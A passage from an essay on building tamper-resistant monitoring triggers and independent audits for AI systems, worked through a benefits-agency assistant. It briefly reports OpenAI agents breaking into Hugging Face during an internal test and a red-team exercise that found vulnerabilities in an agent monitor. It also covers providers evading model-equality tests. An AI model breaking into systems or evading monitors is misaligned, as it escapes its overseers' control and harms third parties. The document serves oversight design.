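| 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Here α, the lowest score a harmful item can get, is 0.85. If the auditor allows an average score of 0.20, at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 23.5% of what users see can be harmful. With direct scoring, the lowest score of a harmful item is 0.10, so the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 200%, and everything users see could be harmful without exceeding the allowed average.

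Under direct scoring, a platform maximizing engagement would show only the disguised version from group 1. It would pass the audit with an average score of 0.15 and 100% harmful content. Under the envelope, its best option would be to show that item 7.4% of the time and a harmless one otherwise, which would cut its engagement by 18%. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the harmful share averaged 100% with direct scoring and 11.6% with the envelope. Using each group's average score instead of its maximum gave 26.6%.

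The guarantee depends on how the variants are grouped. If one harmful variant ends up in a harmless group, the platform can show that variant to everybody. High average agreement among the people who check the groups doesn't prevent this, because the platform can pick the exceptions. Splitting a group can only lower its members' scores, so a platform can also gain by arguing that two variants aren't equivalent. If the detector misses a whole harmful group, so that the group's highest score is 0.05, the limit becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 400%. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such groups separately as uncertified.

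They leave out sampling error, tampering with the labels, and new variants that the auditor hasn't listed. All their scores are synthetic, including those in an example built from a public set of hate-speech test cases. The mathematics is sound, but nobody knows how high α would be on a real platform.

The benefits agency can use the same idea without a grading model. If reviewers count a needless referral to the local office as a failed answer, the developer gains nothing by turning wrong answers into referrals. The agency then has to list the questions the assistant should refer to staff, such as those that depend on a medical assessment, so that reviewers don't count appropriate referrals as failures.

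### Auditors whom the audited party does not choose

A good measure is of little use if the people who apply it want a particular result. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this type of audit. Half of them kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

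- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
- A technical agency repeated some of the readings. Everyone knew that the chance of a repeat was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

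Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in the auditors' honesty doesn't explain the result. The old system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

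The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator willing to punish, so a trigger that leads to no action would probably not have a similar effect.

For the benefits assistant, the equivalent of a repeat reading is a second marking. Each day, an outside auditor could re-mark a random 100 of the 500 answers, which adds a fifth to the marking work. Suppose the true failure rate is 4%, but reviewers pass one failure in four and so record 3%. Over 20 days, the auditor would re-mark 2,000 answers and find about 20 failures that the reviewers had passed. If the auditor instead marked 2,000 new answers and compared its failure rate with the reviewers', chance alone could produce a gap of 0.9 points, almost as large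 as the real gap of 1 point. Marking the same answers twice is much more sensitive, and it also produces a list of answers to discuss.

### Testing which model is running

The agency may also want to know whether the developer still runs the model it promised. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a two-sample test for this. The customer collects answers from the live service and from a trusted reference copy, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Unlike the method of Chauvin and colleagues, this test needs only the text of the answers.

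Suppose the agency asks the reference copy and the live service the same yes-or-no question 200 times each, and gets 124 "yes" answers from the reference copy and 90 from the live service. Two samples from one model would differ by more than 20 only about 5% of the time, so a difference of 34 is good evidence that something has changed. A real test compares whole answers to many prompts. The researchers checked candidate tests on a million outputs from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions.

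*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It reports that the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at one service both differed from the official versions on a mathematics test and a science test. The researchers warn that a pass doesn't certify a service as faithful, because it covers only the prompts they tried. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the real model. The agency can make this harder by using questions that claimants have recently asked.

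The test prevents a silent swap, but it doesn't measure quality. It needs a reference copy that the developer can't alter. At the usual 5% level, a weekly test would produce two or three false alarms a year. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to look more closely, or to ask why the developer didn't announce an update.

### Auditors with access to the inside

External tests can't show why a system got worse or whether the developer's own monitoring works. Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing would give auditors access to models, training processes, internal records and staff. It defines four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company,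 but the third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet.

One part of the proposal suits monitoring triggers especially well. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stop being true. An audit of the benefits assistant would expire when the developer shipped a major update, so the developer couldn't keep citing the old audit.

The proposal is weaker on payment. To protect auditors' independence, it calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. But it only asks for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies' money. Gujarat's experience suggests that such safeguards may achieve little while the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

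In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further and admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator might want such access. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, by which time it may already have caused harm inside the company. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test.

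The first arrangements differ considerably in how independent the evaluators are. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would pay for their own work.

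By mid-October, Anthropic had given six researchers from the non-profit METR employee-level access. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the step but said six people can't audit a whole AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. That seems right for a general audit, but six people could do a lot on a narrower task, such as checking whether one alarm goes off when it should.

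OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Evaluators also need staff who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

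There is some evidence that outsiders with access will publish unwelcome findings. In May, before the pledges, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The work closest to testing a trigger appeared in October. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

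Nobody has measured whether embedded evaluators make companies' reports more accurate or their systems safer, so none of this is comparable to the Gujarat results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims and publish the result. A good first claim to test would be that the company's monitor would detect a fault affecting 0.8% of requests within two days.

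### Judgement with a backstop

After an alarm, the developer can still argue that it doesn't count. The agency can respond by presuming that the latest update caused the failures, much as IFRS 9 applies a rebuttable presumption to late payments. The developer can rebut this with evidence agreed in advance, such as a blind comparison with the previous version. If the previous version does just as badly, the agency sends the affected topics to staff instead.

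A backstop limits argument over whether to roll back in serious cases. Suppose 30 failures in one day lead to an immediate rollback, with no chance to object first. At a true failure rate of 2%, this would practically never happen. At 6%, it would happen after about two days on average. The backstop can only add rollbacks, which was Folpmers's objection to the banks' version, so the agency should set the threshold high enough that a false alarm is very unlikely.

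**Tracking several measures at once** makes it harder to shift a problem to where it isn't measured. If the agency tracks failures, complaints and the share of conversations that users abandon, it is more likely to notice when a developer improves one figure at the expense of another. Each extra measure also adds false alarms, so complaints and abandoned conversations are better used as reasons to investigate than as separate grounds for a rollback.

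**A fixed original baseline** keeps small declines from adding up unnoticed. If the limit is double the current baseline and the developer gets a new baseline after each major update, the failure rate could go from 2% to 4% and then to almost 8% without an alarm. A second limit at three times the launch rate would trigger an alarm at 6%, however often the current baseline changed. If the frozen copy shows that the questions have become harder, the agency can raise the limit openly.

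**Advance registration** requires the agency to publish any new definition, threshold or sampling method a month before it takes effect. An alarm that has already gone off stays under the old rule. The agency also re-marks the stored launch sample under the new definition. In the earlier example, the recorded rate fell from 4.4% to 3.1% when reviewers stopped counting answers that omitted a deadline. If the launch rate under the new definition is 1.4% instead of 2%, the limit falls from 4% to 2.8%, and the assistant's 3.1% is still above it. Burnat and Davidson's guarantee for the semantic envelope similarly requires the auditor to publish the minimum scores for harmful groups before the platform chooses what to show.

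These rules are less well supported than independent measurement. Accountants and legislators adopted some of them after seeing how people got around simpler ones, but the case for using them on AI rests mostly on logic.

### Duties for the developer and the deployer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that requiring only the deployer to meet a safety standard can make an AI product less safe. The case for regulating only the deployer is that the deployer knows how people use the system.

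In their model, a developer first invests in a general-purpose system. A second company, here the deployer, then adapts it for a particular use and can add more safety. They share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. A simplified version of the model shows the mechanism. Suppose each company earns €2 million for every unit of final safety and pays the square of its own contribution, also in millions. Left alone, each contributes one unit:

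| Minimum safety required by law | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | €3.00m | €3.00m |
| 1.6 from the deployer only | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | €3.20m | €0.64m |
| 1.2 from the developer only | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | €2.96m | €3.40m |
| 1.2 from the developer, 2.4 in the final product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | €3.36m | €3.36m |

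In the second row, the developer knows that the deployer must reach 1.6 regardless, so it stops contributing. Final safety falls from 2.0 to 1.6, and the deployer bears the whole cost. With these numbers, any requirement between 1.5 and 2.0 that applies only to the deployer reduces safety, while a requirement above 2.0 doesn't, because it exceeds what the companies would have achieved without it.

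The last row is better for everyone. Each company benefits from the other's contribution, but neither has a reason to contribute as much as would be best for both until the law commits them to it. Laufer and colleagues find both effects in more general versions of the model. The model assumes that both companies obey the minimum and that customers pay for safety. Claimants don't choose their benefits assistant, so the second assumption holds only if the agency's contract rewards safety.

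Burnat and Davidson reach a compatible conclusion in their model of deployers that monitor less because they can't easily change supplier. Sufficiently strong independent audits work however high the switching costs are. In the numerical example, the audits must expose the developer to more than twice as much enforcement as its own required documents do (0.42 against 0.18 on the model's scale). Burnat and Davidson add that an audit carried out for show contributes almost nothing.

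Their model also supports a penalty for harm itself, but the law provides only part of one. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software without requiring proof of fault, but a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Someone who never applied for housing support because an AI system gave them a wrong answer would find that difficult.

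A contract can fill part of the gap by charging the developer for extra failures whether or not an alarm goes off. If the benefits assistant's developer had to pay €20 for each estimated failure above the launch rate, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% would cost it €2,000 a day. The money should go to a fund for claimants, because an agency that kept it would profit from recording more failures. The contract should also let the agency keep its test questions, instructions and marked answers in a form another supplier could use, so that switching is easier.

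### A complete trigger for the benefits assistant

The rule below combines these parts. All of it is public except which answers the auditor will re-mark. The rule assumes that needless referrals were too rare at launch to change the 2% baseline.

| Part | Rule | What it makes harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | An answer fails if it is wrong, omits a deadline or needlessly refers the claimant to staff | Hiding errors behind evasive answers |
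| Sample | 500 random answers from the previous day's real conversations | Training on a fixed test |
| Second marking | An auditor assigned and paid by another public body re-marks 100 of them | Lenient reviewers |
| Baseline | 2% for the whole contract, with a frozen copy of the launch version | Starting afresh after each update |
| Alarm | A running total of daily failures above 13 reaches 9 | Staying just below a daily limit |
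| Confirmation | Staff mark 2,000 answers the next day, and 50 failures confirm the alarm | Blaming an unlucky sample |
| Action | The previous version returns 24 hours later unless the developer proves by blind comparison that it is no better, in which case staff take over the affected topics | Endless argument |
| Backstop | 30 failures in one day lead to an immediate rollback | Delay in serious cases |
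| Changes to the rule | A month's public notice, with the launch sample re-marked | Redefining failure after a bad week |
| Responsible people | The agency's service manager decides and publishes the reasons, and the developer keeps the old versions and logs available | Leaving the problem to somebody else |

The alarm is the CUSUM described earlier, which gives a false alarm about every 420 days. After a false alarm, a healthy assistant would have 50 or more failures in the larger sample of 2,000 answers about 7% of the time, so a needless rollback would happen roughly once in 17 years. If the failure rate rose to 3%, the running total would reach its limit after 4.9 days on average, and the larger sample would confirm the alarm 92% of the time. Claimants would usually have the previous version back in about a week.

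The regular work is 600 markings a day instead of 500. The agency also pays for 2,000 extra markings after each alarm, and the developer pays for the blind comparison if it wants one. This is a reasonable price for an assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day about people's income. A small town with 50 questions a day couldn't run the same trigger, but several towns that use the same assistant could share one.

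The remaining weakness is the definition of a failed answer, because nearly every other part relies on it. Suppose an update makes the assistant give 600-word answers that list every condition, exception and deadline. The answers are correct and complete, and they refer nobody to staff needlessly, but many claimants stop reading before they learn that they qualify. The reviewers would pass these answers, the auditor would agree with the reviewers, and the failure rate might even fall.

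To notice this, the agency would have to find out what claimants did afterwards. It could follow up 200 people a month who qualified for a benefit and count how many applied. If 80% normally apply, the share could differ by almost eight points from one month to the next by chance, so only a large drop would be clear quickly. The results would also arrive weeks or months after the conversations. By then, the developer may have shipped several more updates, and the people who gave up may have lost months of housing support.
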